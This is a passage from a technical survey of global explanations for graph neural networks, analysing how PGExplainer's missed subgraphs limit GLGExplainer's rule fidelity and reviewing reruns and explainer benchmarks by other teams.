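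Rule fidelity depends on several things besides the subgraphs, so the cause of a low score would be hard to identify. On the Mutagenicity validation set, fidelity was 0.84 with six concepts and 0.79 with eight, using the same local explanations. The network that embeds the subgraphs also matters. In the extended abstract's comparison on BAMultiShapes, a graph attention network failed to learn a useful embedding because the nodes had no informative features.

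A high score is also ambiguous. On the three-class version of BAMultiShapes, rule fidelity was 0.97, but one concept consisted of about 20 pieces that were only the outer border of a grid. PGExplainer had extracted nearly all of them from class 1 graphs, and had left out another shape that each of those graphs contained. In the example Azzolin and colleagues show, the correct explanation was the entire grid and a house. The logic network learned to assign class 1 to a grid border on its own, although by the true labels a graph with a grid and no other shape belongs to class 0. That clause helped the rule agree with the GNN because PGExplainer made this mistake mostly in class 1.

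## A two-motif task: how missed subgraphs limit the rule

Elementary probability is enough to calculate exactly how much missed subgraphs limit a rule's fidelity. In a task with two planted motifs, some kinds of misses lower the score but leave the rule correct, while others make the rule wrong and can even raise its score.

### The fidelity ceiling

Let f be the class that the GNN predicts for a randomly chosen graph, and V the graph's concept vector, which records the concepts found among its local explanations. A rule over concepts gives the same class to every graph with the same vector. If 100 graphs share a vector and the GNN puts 70 of them in class 1, any rule disagrees with the GNN on at least 30. The best rule chooses the GNN's most frequent class for each vector, so

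rule fidelity ≤ Σ over v of [ the largest P(f = c, V = v) over all classes c ]

This is the usual argument for the best possible classifier with limited information, and nothing in it is specific to GNNs.

Suppose there are two classes and the GNN predicts each for half of the graphs. Let P₁(v) and P₀(v) be the shares of class 1 and class 0 graphs that have vector v. Each term in the sum is then half the larger of P₁(v) and P₀(v). The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, which gives

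ceiling = (1 + TV) / 2, where TV = ½ Σ over v of |P₁(v) − P₀(v)|

TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the vectors have the same distribution in both classes, and 1 if no vector occurs in both.

The ceiling applies to the concept vector, so a bad grouping of subgraphs can lower the ceiling even if the explainer is perfect. For example, if houses and grids fall into one concept, a graph with both has the same vector as a graph with only one of them. The example below avoids this by giving each motif its own concept.

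### Random misses

Suppose a GNN predicts class 1 when a graph contains both a house and a grid. Half of the graphs contain both. The rest are in class 0, split equally between graphs with only a house and graphs with only a grid. If an explainer returned every motif, the rule "house and grid" would have a fidelity of 1.

Now suppose the explainer finds each motif 80% of the time, independently of everything else, and never returns a motif that is not there. The vectors then have these frequencies:

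| Vector (house, grid) | Share of class 1 | Share of class 0 | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 |

The best rule is still "house and grid". It agrees with the GNN on 64% of class 1 and all of class 0, so its fidelity is 0.82. The rule would match the GNN every time if it were applied by searching the original graphs for houses and grids, so the missing 0.18 comes entirely from subgraphs the explainer missed.

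If the explainer finds each motif with probability p, the rule's fidelity is at most (1 + p²)/2 as long as p is at least one half. Below that, the best rule is no longer the correct one. At p = 0.4, the explainer returns a lone house for 24% of class 1 graphs but only 20% of class 0 graphs, so a lone house becomes evidence for class 1. The best rule is then "house or grid", with a fidelity of 0.62.

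### Systematic misses

A different explainer might find every motif that occurs alone but return only the house when a graph contains both. All class 1 graphs then have the vector (1, 0), and so do the class 0 graphs that contain only a house. The rule with the highest fidelity is "house", which scores 0.75 even though it is wrong. Because the vector (1, 1) never occurs, the correct rule would put every graph in class 0 and score only 0.5.

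The full clause in GLGExplainer's format would be "house and not grid", which the published style shortens to "house". Searching the original graphs for a house would match the GNN on 75% of them, but searching with the full clause would match on only 25%, because every class 1 graph contains a grid.

This explainer misses one motif in three. An explainer that missed the same proportion at random would produce the correct rule, but with a fidelity of only 0.72. Judging local explanations by rule fidelity, as Azzolin and colleagues suggest, would therefore favor the explainer that leads to the wrong rule.

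The wrong rule's score also depends on the dataset. If only one in ten class 0 graphs contained a house and the others contained a grid, the rule "house" would have a fidelity of 0.95 with the same explainer, because few graphs would show that a house alone is not enough.

A threshold, such as the 40% drop rule of Azzolin and colleagues, can cause this kind of miss even when the edge weights are reasonable. Suppose house edges have a weight of 0.9, grid edges 0.5 and background edges 0.1. In a graph with only a grid, the first large drop comes after the grid edges, so the explanation keeps the grid. In a graph with both motifs, the weights drop by 44% between the house and the grid, so the explanation loses the grid. A fixed threshold of 0.4 would keep both.

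### Representativeness and class-discriminability

A motif's recall is the proportion of graphs containing it for which the explainer returns it, measured separately for each combination of motifs in which it occurs. The explanations are fully representative if every motif that the GNN uses has a recall of 1 in every combination. An average over all combinations is not enough, because it can hide a motif that the explainer always misses in one kind of graph.

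Class-discriminability is the total variation distance between the concept vectors of the two predicted classes. It has to be computed from all of a graph's subgraphs together. With a perfect explainer, half of the subgraphs in each class are houses and half are grids, so a single subgraph carries no information about the class, although a graph's full set determines it.

| Explainer | Recall of house | Recall of grid alone | Recall of grid beside a house | TV | Ceiling | Best rule |
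|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% at random | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.82 | house and grid |
| Misses a third at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.72 | house and grid |
| Drops the grid beside a house | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | house |
| Never finds a grid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | house |

Misses are systematic when the explainer keeps missing the same motif, either in every graph or in one kind of graph. The explainer that misses the grid when a graph also contains a house still returns grids from other graphs, so a user who searched the class 1 graphs for every returned motif would find the missing grids. The same search would not reveal the problem with the explainer that never finds a grid, because grids would not be among the motifs the user searched for.

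With two equally common classes, a rule fidelity of F implies a total variation distance of at least 2F − 1. High fidelity is therefore good evidence of class-discriminability, but little evidence of representativeness. An explainer can reach a distance of 1 by choosing subgraphs that encode the predicted label, regardless of what the GNN used to make its prediction.

Published scores with similar names measure something else. *GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) introduces a local explainer that calculates each edge's contribution to the output directly instead of training a mask, and tests it with two new scores, discriminability and stability. Discriminability is the distance between the two classes' average vectors. Each vector comes from running the GNN on an explanation alone and is the GNN's representation of that subgraph just before the final classifier. Only graphs that the GNN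 classifies correctly are included. The two averages could coincide even if the classes did not overlap, for example if the house-only and grid-only explanations lay on opposite sides of the class 1 explanations.

Stability is the share of graphs covered by the k most common explanations. Lu and colleagues want an explainer to cover many graphs with few motifs, which is also useful for a global explainer. But an explainer can score high by making the same mistake consistently. The explainer that drops the grid beside a house would have perfect stability on class 1 with k = 1, because it always returns a house. The explainer that misses 20% of motifs at random would score only 0.64.

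BA-2Motifs is a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either a house or a cycle. Lu and colleagues plotted the vectors of explanations for this dataset that left out 70% of the edges. Most of PGExplainer's explanations for the two classes lay close together. SubgraphX separated most of them, and GOAt separated them completely. GOAt covered every graph of the house class with only three different explanations.

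### The same task with trained GNNs

Longa and colleagues built a dataset, Grid-House, with almost exactly this task. Each graph is a random network with a house, a 3 × 3 grid or both attached, and only graphs with both belong to class 1. The table shows how PGExplainer did on five types of GNN. The plausibility scores are AUROCs for nodes instead of edges, and each node's weight is the average of its edges' weights. Fidelity is the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency.

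| GNN | Plausibility, class 0 | Plausibility, class 1 | Fidelity, class 0 | Fidelity, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinCutPool | 0.978 | 0.968 | −0.015 | 0.661 |
| Cheb | 0.984 | 0.886 | 0.092 | 0.790 |
| GCN | 0.795 | 0.756 | 0.121 | 0.784 |
| Set2Set | 0.679 | 0.621 | 0.134 | 0.570 |
| GIN | 0.452 | 0.336 | 0.225 | 0.186 |

Plausibility on class 1 ranges from 0.336 to 0.968, even though the task and the explainer are the same in every row. A global explainer would therefore receive nearly complete motifs from one accurate GNN and mostly background from another. The GIN result is worse than chance. PGExplainer tended to weight motif nodes lower than background nodes, which suggests a systematic error and not just noise.

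Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. The house has five nodes and the grid has nine. If an explainer always ranked the house nodes at the top and the grid nodes no better than chance, its AUROC would be (5 + 9 × 0.5)/14, or 0.68. An explainer that ranked all 14 nodes slightly better than chance could get the same score. The GCN and Set2Set scores therefore don't show whether PGExplainer missed motifs at random or consistently missed one of them.

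Fidelity is probably low on class 0 because removing the house from a graph that has no grid gives the GNN no evidence for class 1, so its prediction barely changes. The necessity score is then close to zero, which lowers the harmonic mean even when the explainer has found the planted motif. Longa and colleagues describe a related effect they call laziness, where a GNN can learn the patterns of only one class and predict the other when those patterns are absent. On class 0, the explanations with the highest fidelity mixed part of a motif with part of the random network.

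Unreliable explanations of class 0 graphs harm a global rule less than missed motifs in class 1 graphs do. If the explainer returns only background from class 0 graphs but both motifs from every class 1 graph, the concept vectors still separate the classes perfectly.

### Why PGExplainer can miss motifs

PGExplainer scores each edge from the final vectors of the two nodes the edge connects, so it can give two edges different scores only if those vectors differ. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular predictions, describes an extreme case in which an edge in the relevant pattern and an irrelevant edge both connect nodes whose final vectors are zero. PGExplainer must then give both edges the same score, however well it is trained.

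Another limit concerns how much of the graph each score can depend on. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, call an explanation function r-local if it meets two conditions:

- Whether a node belongs to the explanation depends on the graph only through the part within r steps of that node.
- An edge of the graph belongs to the explanation if and only if both of its end nodes do.

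They state that PGExplainer is ℓ-local when the GNN has ℓ layers, because message passing reaches at most ℓ steps. The second condition fits PGExplainer only loosely, because PGExplainer scores edges and so can keep two sides of a triangle and drop the third, which an r-local function cannot do.

Their theorem concerns a task with s possible motifs, g₁ to g_s, in which any one motif is enough for class 1. A random variable Eᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ, and the graph then contains gᵢ. The label is Y = max(E₁, …, E_s), and the rest of the graph, G₀, consists of irrelevant edges. The theorem assumes that:

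- G₀ is an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every possible edge occurs independently with the same probability, below one half
- each motif has a radius of at most r and a diameter of at most r′
- any two motifs are more than r steps apart
- the variables Eᵢ are independent, and each pᵢ is at least the probability that gᵢ appears in G₀ by chance

Huang and colleagues judge an explanation G′ of a graph G by how small it makes

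I(G, G′) + α CE(Y, f(G′))

The first term is the mutual information between the graph and the explanation, which favours explanations that reveal little about the graph. The second is the cross-entropy between the label and the classifier's output on the explanation alone. The expected number of edges in G′ must not exceed a budget γ, which the theorem sets to the number of edges in the largest motif. The theorem has three parts:

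- (a) The best possible classifier predicts class 1 exactly when the graph contains at least one of the motifs.
- (b) For every r-local explanation function, there is a value α′ such that the function is suboptimal for this classifier whenever α > α′.
- (c) There are k ≤ s explanation functions, each r′-local, and a combined function that always returns the output of one of them, such that the combined function is optimal for all sufficiently large α.

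The argument for part (b) starts with large α, where preserving the prediction matters most, so the best explanation of a class 1 graph is one of its motifs. An r-local function cannot return g₂ only when g₁ is absent, because g₁ is too far away to affect the decision about g₂. It must treat g₂ the same way whether or not g₁ is present, and this uses up the edge budget.

Suppose there are two motifs, g₁ and g₂, with six edges each, and each occurs in 80% of graphs. Keeping every motif would take 9.6 edges on average, but the budget is six. A local function can therefore keep at most 62.5% of the motif edges on average. A function of the whole graph can return g₁ when it is present and g₂ otherwise, so it never returns more than six edges. Huang and colleagues use the same construction to prove part (c).

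The paper only outlines its argument for part (b), and the last step works only if the motifs are so common that keeping all of them would exceed the budget. If each motif occurred in 30% of graphs, keeping them all would take 3.6 edges on average, well within the budget. A local function that returns both motifs might still be suboptimal, because the mutual information term penalises it for returning two when one would preserve the prediction. But a global explainer would benefit from having both.

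### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to the house-and-grid task, where class 1 requires both motifs. In this task, a local function that returns every house and every grid gives a perfect concept vector if the size limit allows it, so locality alone does not keep the rule's score below 1.

Locality prevents one kind of systematic miss. If the house is far enough from the grid, PGExplainer's scores for the grid cannot depend on whether the house is there. An explainer that drops the grid only when a house is also present must therefore do so for another reason, such as the motifs being close together or the threshold depending on all the weights in the graph. The 40% rule and top-k selection both depend on the whole graph, so the subgraphs a global explainer receives need not be local in the theorem's sense.

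Identical motifs are an easier case. Luo and colleagues show a molecule with two nitro groups in which PGExplainer finds both. Because two identical groups with similar surroundings have similar vectors, they get similar scores, and PGExplainer will tend to find both or miss both. A nitro group and an amino group have no such connection, so it may find one and miss the other.

The assumptions also exclude many real graphs. Huang and colleagues present MUTAG, where either NO₂ or NH₂ indicates mutagenicity, as an instance of their task. But molecules are not Erdős–Rényi graphs with planted motifs, and the two groups are not always far apart. If they are on neighbouring carbons of a benzene ring, their nitrogen atoms are only three bonds apart, too close for the theorem when the GNN has three layers. The theorem also assumes the best possible classifier, whereas a trained GNN may rely on only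 one of the motifs or on something else.

### K-FactExplainer

Part (c) suggests combining several local explainers, which is what Huang and colleagues do in K-FactExplainer. It has k small networks, each of which scores edges in the same way as PGExplainer's. Another network reads the vectors of all the nodes in the graph and outputs k weights that sum to 1. The final probability of keeping an edge is

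ω̄ᵢⱼ = Σ over t from 1 to k of P(t) ωᵢⱼᵗ

where ωᵢⱼᵗ is the probability from network t and P(t) is that network's weight. Since the weights depend on the whole graph, the score of a grid edge can now depend on a distant house. All the networks train together, using the same comparison of predictions as PGExplainer.

To choose k, Huang and colleagues run an existing explainer such as PGExplainer and count how many neighbourhoods they need to cover the nodes in its explanation. They take the largest count over all graphs as an upper bound. They therefore don't need to know the motifs in advance, but they may not count a motif that the existing explainer misses.

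The most direct test of the theorem's idea is BA-4motifs, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 graphs in which each class has two possible motifs. Huang and colleagues measure coverage, which is roughly the share of a motif's edges that are among the explainer's highest-scoring edges. PGExplainer's coverage was 0.433. K-FactExplainer's was 0.442 with one network, 0.615 with two and 0.712 with three. AUROC rose much less, from 0.755 for PGExplainer to 0.789 for K-FactExplainer with three networks.

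When a graph contains several motifs, the coverage score counts only the best-covered one. This suits a task where any one motif is enough, but an explainer that always found the house and never the grid could get a high score. The optimal function in the proof of part (c) also returns only one motif when several are present. A global explainer would get the other motif only from graphs that don't also contain the returned one.

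On the six main datasets, Huang and colleagues report these AUROC values, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | PGExplainer | K-FactExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.843 | 0.915 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.566 | 0.821 |
| BA-Community | 0.825 | 0.974 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.679 | 0.770 |
| Tree-Circles | 0.760 | 0.779 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.999 | 1.000 |

MUTAG is the only one of these that Huang and colleagues treat as a task with several motifs. K-FactExplainer scored 0.769 there with one network and 0.915 with ten. With one network it is nearly the same as PGExplainer, yet their scores differ by 0.074, about as much as the reported gain of 0.072 over PGExplainer. PGExplainer's scores also had a standard deviation of 0.162. The increase from one network to ten is better evidence that the extra networks help.

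The gain on BA-2motifs is doubtful. When Huang and colleagues varied k from 1 to 60, the highest score on that dataset was 0.588, far below the 0.821 in the main comparison. The baseline is also uncertain, since *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports 0.734 for PGExplainer on the same dataset.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gains on single-motif datasets to a different problem, which they call lossy aggregation. A GNN with short node vectors loses information when it combines neighbours, and several explainer networks together may recover more of what remains. To test this, they lengthened the vectors from 20 to 80. On Tree-Circles, the score with one network rose from 0.758 to 0.871, and adding networks no longer helped. On BA-Community, adding networks also stopped helping, but the score stayed near 0.90, below the 0.952 that 60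 networks had reached with the shorter vectors, so lost information does not seem to explain the whole gain on that dataset.

All these experiments score individual explanations against known motifs. Huang and colleagues did not build a global rule from K-FactExplainer's subgraphs, so they did not measure the method's effect on rule fidelity.

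## Reruns of GLGExplainer by other teams

Three groups have run GLGExplainer as a baseline for their own explainers and got much worse results than Azzolin and colleagues. They mostly blame PGExplainer's subgraphs. The runs only partly support this, because a rule can also go wrong when GLGExplainer groups the subgraphs into concepts, or when a single subgraph is used to represent a whole concept.

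### The GraphTrail rerun

Armgaan and colleagues ran the public GLGExplainer code with its recommended settings to compare it with GraphTrail, their own method, which doesn't use local explainers. They used three random seeds and tested the rules on 20% of each dataset. Two of their datasets, MUTAG (188 molecules) and NCI1 (4,110 molecules labelled by anticancer activity), were not in the GLGExplainer paper.

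| Dataset | Original rule fidelity | Rule fidelity in the rerun | Rerun with one subgraph per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.48 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| MUTAG | not tested | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.61 ± 0.20 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.06 |
| NCI1 | not tested | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |

For the last column, they replaced each concept with the subgraph closest to its prototype and counted the concept as present in every graph that contains this subgraph. A person reading the rule would apply it this way.

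The two classes of BAMultiShapes are about equally common, so a fidelity of 0.48 is no better than guessing. The score of 0.00 is far worse, probably because the rules matched every graph to either no class or both classes. The MUTAG test set has only about 38 molecules, so a single molecule changes the score by almost three percentage points, which helps explain the wide spread.

The two teams measured fidelity slightly differently. Azzolin and colleagues compared the GNN with GLGExplainer's logic network, while Armgaan and colleagues compared it with the extracted formula. But both teams also scored the formula against the true labels, and its accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.46 on BAMultiShapes and from 0.79 to 0.55 on Mutagenicity, so the choice of measure does not explain the gap.

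The rerun also used different GNNs. Azzolin and colleagues explained three-layer GCNs, whereas the rerun used a GIN for BAMultiShapes and NCI1 and a graph attention network (GAT) for the other two datasets. The GIN was 94% accurate on BAMultiShapes, matching the original GNN's training accuracy, so a poor GNN is not the reason for the low score there. Switching to a GCN gave a fidelity of 0.49, and other ways of pooling the node vectors gave 0.50 and 0.52. On Mutagenicity, fidelity stayed between 0.62 and 0.68 for every GNN and pooling method. Those GNNs were 75% to 79% accurate, compared with 86% for the original, which may account for some of the gap.

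GLGExplainer did reach a high fidelity of 0.93 with one combination, a GAT on BAMultiShapes, but this GAT was only 50% accurate. A GAT takes weighted averages of node features, and all nodes in this dataset have the same features, so every average is the same vector and the GAT cannot distinguish a house from a grid. It probably gives nearly every graph the same class, and a rule that always predicts that class would match the GAT almost perfectly.

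### The filter on PGExplainer's training graphs

Armgaan and colleagues suspect that the original Mutagenicity score was inflated because PGExplainer's public code removes every training molecule that lacks the expected motifs, NO₂ and NH₂. When they trained PGExplainer on all molecules, GLGExplainer received more varied subgraphs and its performance fell.

The filter probably helps because PGExplainer is trained to preserve the GNN's predictions. If every training molecule contains a nitro or amino group, and the GNN classes most of them as mutagenic, giving high scores to the bonds in those groups is a good way to do this. Without the filter, the same small network must also preserve thousands of "not mutagenic" predictions, for which there is no known motif, and it may learn to give high scores to ordinary carbon bonds as well.

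Armgaan and colleagues call this test data leakage, but the filter acts on training graphs and reveals no test labels. The problem is that it supplies PGExplainer with the expected motifs, which nobody would know for a new dataset. Together with the F1 threshold, this makes the nitro group's appearance in the published rule even weaker evidence of discovery.

Armgaan and colleagues give no scores for the same GNN with and without the filter, so how much it raises fidelity is unknown. The filter also cannot explain the larger fall on BAMultiShapes, where Azzolin and colleagues trained PGExplainer on the ordinary training split. Armgaan and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the published subgraphs for that dataset even after extensive tuning, and they say the PGExplainer settings are unclear. The appendix of the original paper does list some settings, including five training epochs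 and a learning rate of 0.007.

### Mixed concepts

Armgaan and colleagues also drew random members of GLGExplainer's concepts. In one MUTAG run, a sample of five subgraphs for class 0 contained four different structures. In another run, similar subgraphs appeared under both classes. On BAMultiShapes, two of the concepts were empty and the rest did not resemble the planted shapes.

These drawings suggest that the concepts were much less pure than the original ones, but the team did not calculate concept purity, so the size of the difference is unclear. Mixed concepts do not necessarily lower rule fidelity, as the original test with only two concepts on BAMultiShapes showed. Mixing matters more when a single subgraph has to represent the whole concept, and Armgaan and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the last column of their results to this.

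### Data-grounded fidelity

The *LogicXGNN* team gave this kind of test a name and an exact definition. Data-grounded fidelity is the share of graphs on which a rule agrees with the GNN when every concept in the rule is an actual subgraph. To score a graph, the team searches it for each of these subgraphs with an exact matching algorithm and then checks the rule for each class. If exactly one rule holds, its class is the prediction. If no rule holds, or more than one does, the graph counts as an error. The score is

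Fid_D = Σ over G of w(y_G) × [ŷ_G = y_G] / Σ over G of w(y_G)

Here y_G is the class the GNN predicts for graph G, ŷ_G is the class the rules predict, and the square bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The weight w gives rare classes more influence. If the weights give two classes equal influence overall, a rule that always predicts the same class scores 50%.

The team applied the measure to GLGExplainer on five datasets, explaining a GCN in each case and averaging over three seeds. BBBP contains 2,050 molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. In IMDB, each graph shows which actors in a film appeared together.

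| Dataset | Rule fidelity (%) | Data-grounded fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 ± 0.5 | 31.1 ± 5.8 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 ± 2.2 | 39.0 ± 3.0 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 ± 2.5 | 9.6 ± 7.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| BBBP | 52.5 ± 0.5 | no rules |

On three larger datasets, with between 12,725 and 203,088 graphs, GLGExplainer did not finish within 12 hours.

The BBBP row looks contradictory because it reports a rule fidelity for a method that produced no rules. The first column probably follows the original paper and scores the logic network, which always outputs a class, even when GLGExplainer cannot extract a formula from it. If so, the difference between the columns also includes whatever the formula failed to capture from the network.

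### How perfect subgraphs can lead to a bad grounded rule

A data-grounded score far below 50% means most graphs satisfied the rules of both classes or of neither. This can happen even if PGExplainer makes no mistakes. Suppose a GNN classifies 50 of 100 molecules as mutagenic, 30 because of a nitro group and 20 because of an amino group. PGExplainer finds all these groups, and also returns a carbon–carbon bond from every non-mutagenic molecule and from some of the mutagenic ones.

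GLGExplainer puts the nitro and amino groups in concept A and the carbon bonds in concept B. The complete rules are "mutagenic if A" and "not mutagenic if B and not A", and they match the GNN on all 100 molecules. The published style leaves out negated concepts, so the second rule becomes "not mutagenic if B".

Now let a nitro group represent A and a carbon–carbon bond represent B, and suppose every molecule contains such a bond:

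| Molecules | Result with the shortened rules | Result with the complete rules |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with a nitro group | both rules hold: wrong | mutagenic: right |
| 20 with an amino group | not mutagenic: wrong | not mutagenic: wrong |
| 50 non-mutagenic | not mutagenic: right | not mutagenic: right |
| Data-grounded fidelity | 50% | 80% |

The 20 errors that remain with the complete rules come from the mixed concept, because a nitro group cannot represent an amino group. The other 30 come from leaving out the negation. The *LogicXGNN* paper does not state whether its scoring kept GLGExplainer's negated concepts. Dropping them could change the results considerably.

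With the shortened rules, all the errors are on mutagenic molecules. The real results on Mutagenicity were similarly one-sided. The LogicXGNN team also measured coverage, the share of a class's graphs that the rules classify correctly using only subgraphs that occur in real molecules. GLGExplainer's coverage was 6.1% for the mutagenic class and 75.0% for the non-mutagenic class.

The same team found another source of conflict on Mutagenicity, where a subgraph in the rule for one class was part of a larger subgraph in the rule for the other. Every molecule that contains the larger subgraph satisfies both rules. Restoring the negations would not necessarily help, since no molecule can satisfy a clause that requires the larger subgraph and forbids the smaller one. GLGExplainer avoids the conflict during training because it assigns each subgraph that PGExplainer returns to a single concept, without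 checking whether the original molecule also contains the subgraphs of other concepts.

The LogicXGNN team attributes GLGExplainer's score of zero on IMDB to subgraphs that match no real graph. This cannot be literally true, since GLGExplainer's subgraphs are pieces of real graphs. They may instead be too large to recur in the test set, or so small that they occur in both classes, either of which would produce a score of zero.

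### Instability and the original team's response

*LogicXGNN* also measured how consistently GLGExplainer chooses its subgraphs. The stability score is the number of subgraphs that appear in all three runs, divided by the number in the run with the most. With five or six concepts per class on Mutagenicity, GLGExplainer scored 40%. A user who repeated the whole process, including training the GNN, would therefore see a substantially different explanation. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because GNNs trained with different seeds can rely on different patterns.

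Armgaan and colleagues emailed the original authors about the discrepancies and received no answer. The LogicXGNN team did get a reply, though their paper is the only source for it. According to that paper, the original authors gave advice on running PGExplainer and confirmed that they too had found it hard to reproduce results consistently, because of "high stochasticity" in training.

Random variation between seeds is not enough to explain the lower fidelity, however. If the original 0.96 and the rerun's 0.48 on BAMultiShapes came from the same wide distribution, the scores within each rerun should also vary widely, but the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.02 in the GraphTrail rerun and 0.005 in the LogicXGNN rerun. Three seeds are few, but the small spread suggests a consistent difference in the set-up. The original standard deviation was also small, at 0.03, perhaps because all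 five runs used the same stored local explanations.

The LogicXGNN team calls its results largely consistent with the original paper and says its rule fidelity "aligns closely" with both the original and the GraphTrail figures, but those two sets of figures are too far apart for it to match both. The team's fidelity scores of 57.5% on BAMultiShapes and 62.2% on Mutagenicity are far below the original 96% and 81%. Its scores are close to the GraphTrail rerun on Mutagenicity and NCI1, and about nine points higher on BAMultiShapes.

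The reruns agree even though the teams used different GNNs and apparently different versions of PGExplainer. Armgaan and colleagues refer to the version in PyTorch Geometric, a standard software library, while the LogicXGNN team used the official code. A fault in one version is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores. Armgaan and colleagues found the filter on training graphs in the official code, but the LogicXGNN team does not report whether it kept the filter.

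Both teams reran GLGExplainer to compare it with a rival method, so they had less reason to tune it than its inventors did. The LogicXGNN team also gave GLGExplainer concepts that LogicXGNN had learned, as a substitute for domain knowledge. The team does not explain at which step it added these concepts, so they could have helped GLGExplainer or forced it into unsuitable categories. For MUTAG, NCI1, IMDB and BBBP, neither team had original settings to follow, even for the number of concepts.

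### Node classification and two visual checks

Azzolin and colleagues expected their method to extend easily to other classification tasks on graphs if a suitable local explainer was available. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, tested the method on node classification, where the GNN assigns a class to each node of one large graph. They cut out the neighbourhood of each node and treated each neighbourhood as a separate graph with that node's class.

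When one team reran GLGExplainer on eight datasets, it produced no formula on three and ran out of memory on another three. Its fidelity was 0.22 on Minesweeper and 0.30 on BA-Shapes. The team says the formulas are missing because either the logic network failed to imitate the GNN or the extraction step failed to turn that network into a formula. They attribute the memory problem to searches for matching subgraphs, but GLGExplainer as published compares vectors and does not need such searches.

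These results are weak evidence about local explanations. Several of the datasets have hundreds or thousands of features per node, so the same subgraph rarely occurs twice, and concepts based on recurring motifs may not suit the task. On Minesweeper, where the GNN has to find mines in a grid and 20% of the cells contain one, it was 80.4% accurate. That is barely better than always answering "no mine", so there are few patterns for any explainer to find. BA-Shapes is a fairer test, since its classes depend on a planted house shape and the GNN was 95.7% accurate.

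In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared GLGExplainer by eye with their own model, GraphOracle. On MUTAG, they looked at the first subgraph GLGExplainer gave for each class and did not find the nitro group. On BA-2Motifs, they looked at the first four subgraphs for each class and found neither the house nor the cycle. They attribute the failure largely to the local explanations but did not test this.

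Their settings suggest two possible causes. They gave GLGExplainer two concepts, one per class, which may have forced different subgraphs into the same concept. They also explained GINs, for which the local explanations may have been poor, since PGExplainer did worse than chance on a GIN in the house-and-grid experiments of Longa and colleagues. A few drawings are not enough to tell whether the problem lay in the clustering or in the local explanations.

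### Local explanation, clustering and grounding

A GLGExplainer rule can lose information at three points. PGExplainer may return the wrong subgraphs, the clustering may put subgraphs with different meanings into one concept, and grounding may replace a useful concept with an unrepresentative subgraph. Each loss needs its own comparison:

| Loss | Comparison that would isolate it | Evidence from the reruns |
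|---|---|---|
| Local explanation | Best rule over the returned subgraphs, grouped by exact shape, against a perfect score | No such test; few planted motifs among the subgraphs shown |
| Clustering | The same subgraphs grouped by exact shape, against GLGExplainer's concepts | Drawings of mixed concepts, without purity scores |
| Grounding | The rule over concepts, against the same rule over the subgraphs shown to users | Measured by two teams |

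The loss from grounding, which replaces concepts with subgraphs, is the only one that anyone has measured separately, and the two measurements differ. On NCI1, the loss was 8 points in the rerun by Armgaan and colleagues and 48 points in the *LogicXGNN* rerun. On BAMultiShapes, it was 48 points in the first rerun and 26 in the second. Differences in the GNNs, the chosen subgraphs and the treatment of conflicting rules could all contribute. Better local explanations might reduce this loss by making the concepts more uniform, but they would not remove it, as the example with nitro and amino groups shows.

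The rest of the shortfall, from a perfect score down to the rule fidelity over concepts, combines losses from local explanation and clustering with failures of the logic network, so a low score does not prove that the subgraphs lacked information about the class. The evidence against the local explanations is strongest on the synthetic datasets. GLGExplainer displays only subgraphs that PGExplainer returned. If PGExplainer had regularly returned complete houses and grids, at least some of the displayed subgraphs should have been recognisable, but none were in the GraphTrail rerun on BAMultiShapes. The evidence from Mutagenicity is weaker because the GNNs were less accurate and nobody has a complete list of the patterns they used.

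One small experiment would narrow down the cause of the lower fidelity in the reruns. The public GLGExplainer code includes the original local explanations, so a team could run the remaining steps on them with new seeds. If fidelity on BAMultiShapes returned to about 0.96, the problem in the reruns would come from the new local explanations or the new GNNs, not from the clustering or the logic network. Neither team reports running this test. A second run, using the original GNN and subgraphs from a newly trained PGExplainer, would then separate the effect of the GNN from that of the local explainer.

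## Comparisons of explainers across many datasets

If PGExplainer's subgraphs limit GLGExplainer, a better local explainer should lead to better rules. Several teams have compared local explainers on many datasets, but no established explainer did well on all of them, and their ranking often changed with the GNN. The teams scored individual explanations and did not build global rules from them. Some of the scores are hard to interpret, because a GNN's output on a cut-out subgraph may change for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the explanation.

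### Twelve explainers on synthetic graphs

Longa and colleagues compared twelve explainers on eight types of GNN, using six synthetic datasets with planted answers. In four of them, the GNN classifies whole graphs:

- Grid: half of the random graphs have a 3 × 3 grid attached.
- Grid-House: the house-and-grid task described earlier.
- Stars: the class depends on whether a graph has one star-shaped motif, two, or more than two.
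- House-Color: every graph has one house in a single colour, blue for one class and green for the other, and may have other houses in mixed colours.

In the other two, Shapes and Infection, the GNN classifies the nodes of one large graph.

Besides GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, the study included several gradient-based explainers, which measure how much the GNN's output responds to small changes in a node or edge. It also included RG-Explainer, which uses reinforcement learning to grow a subgraph from a starting node.

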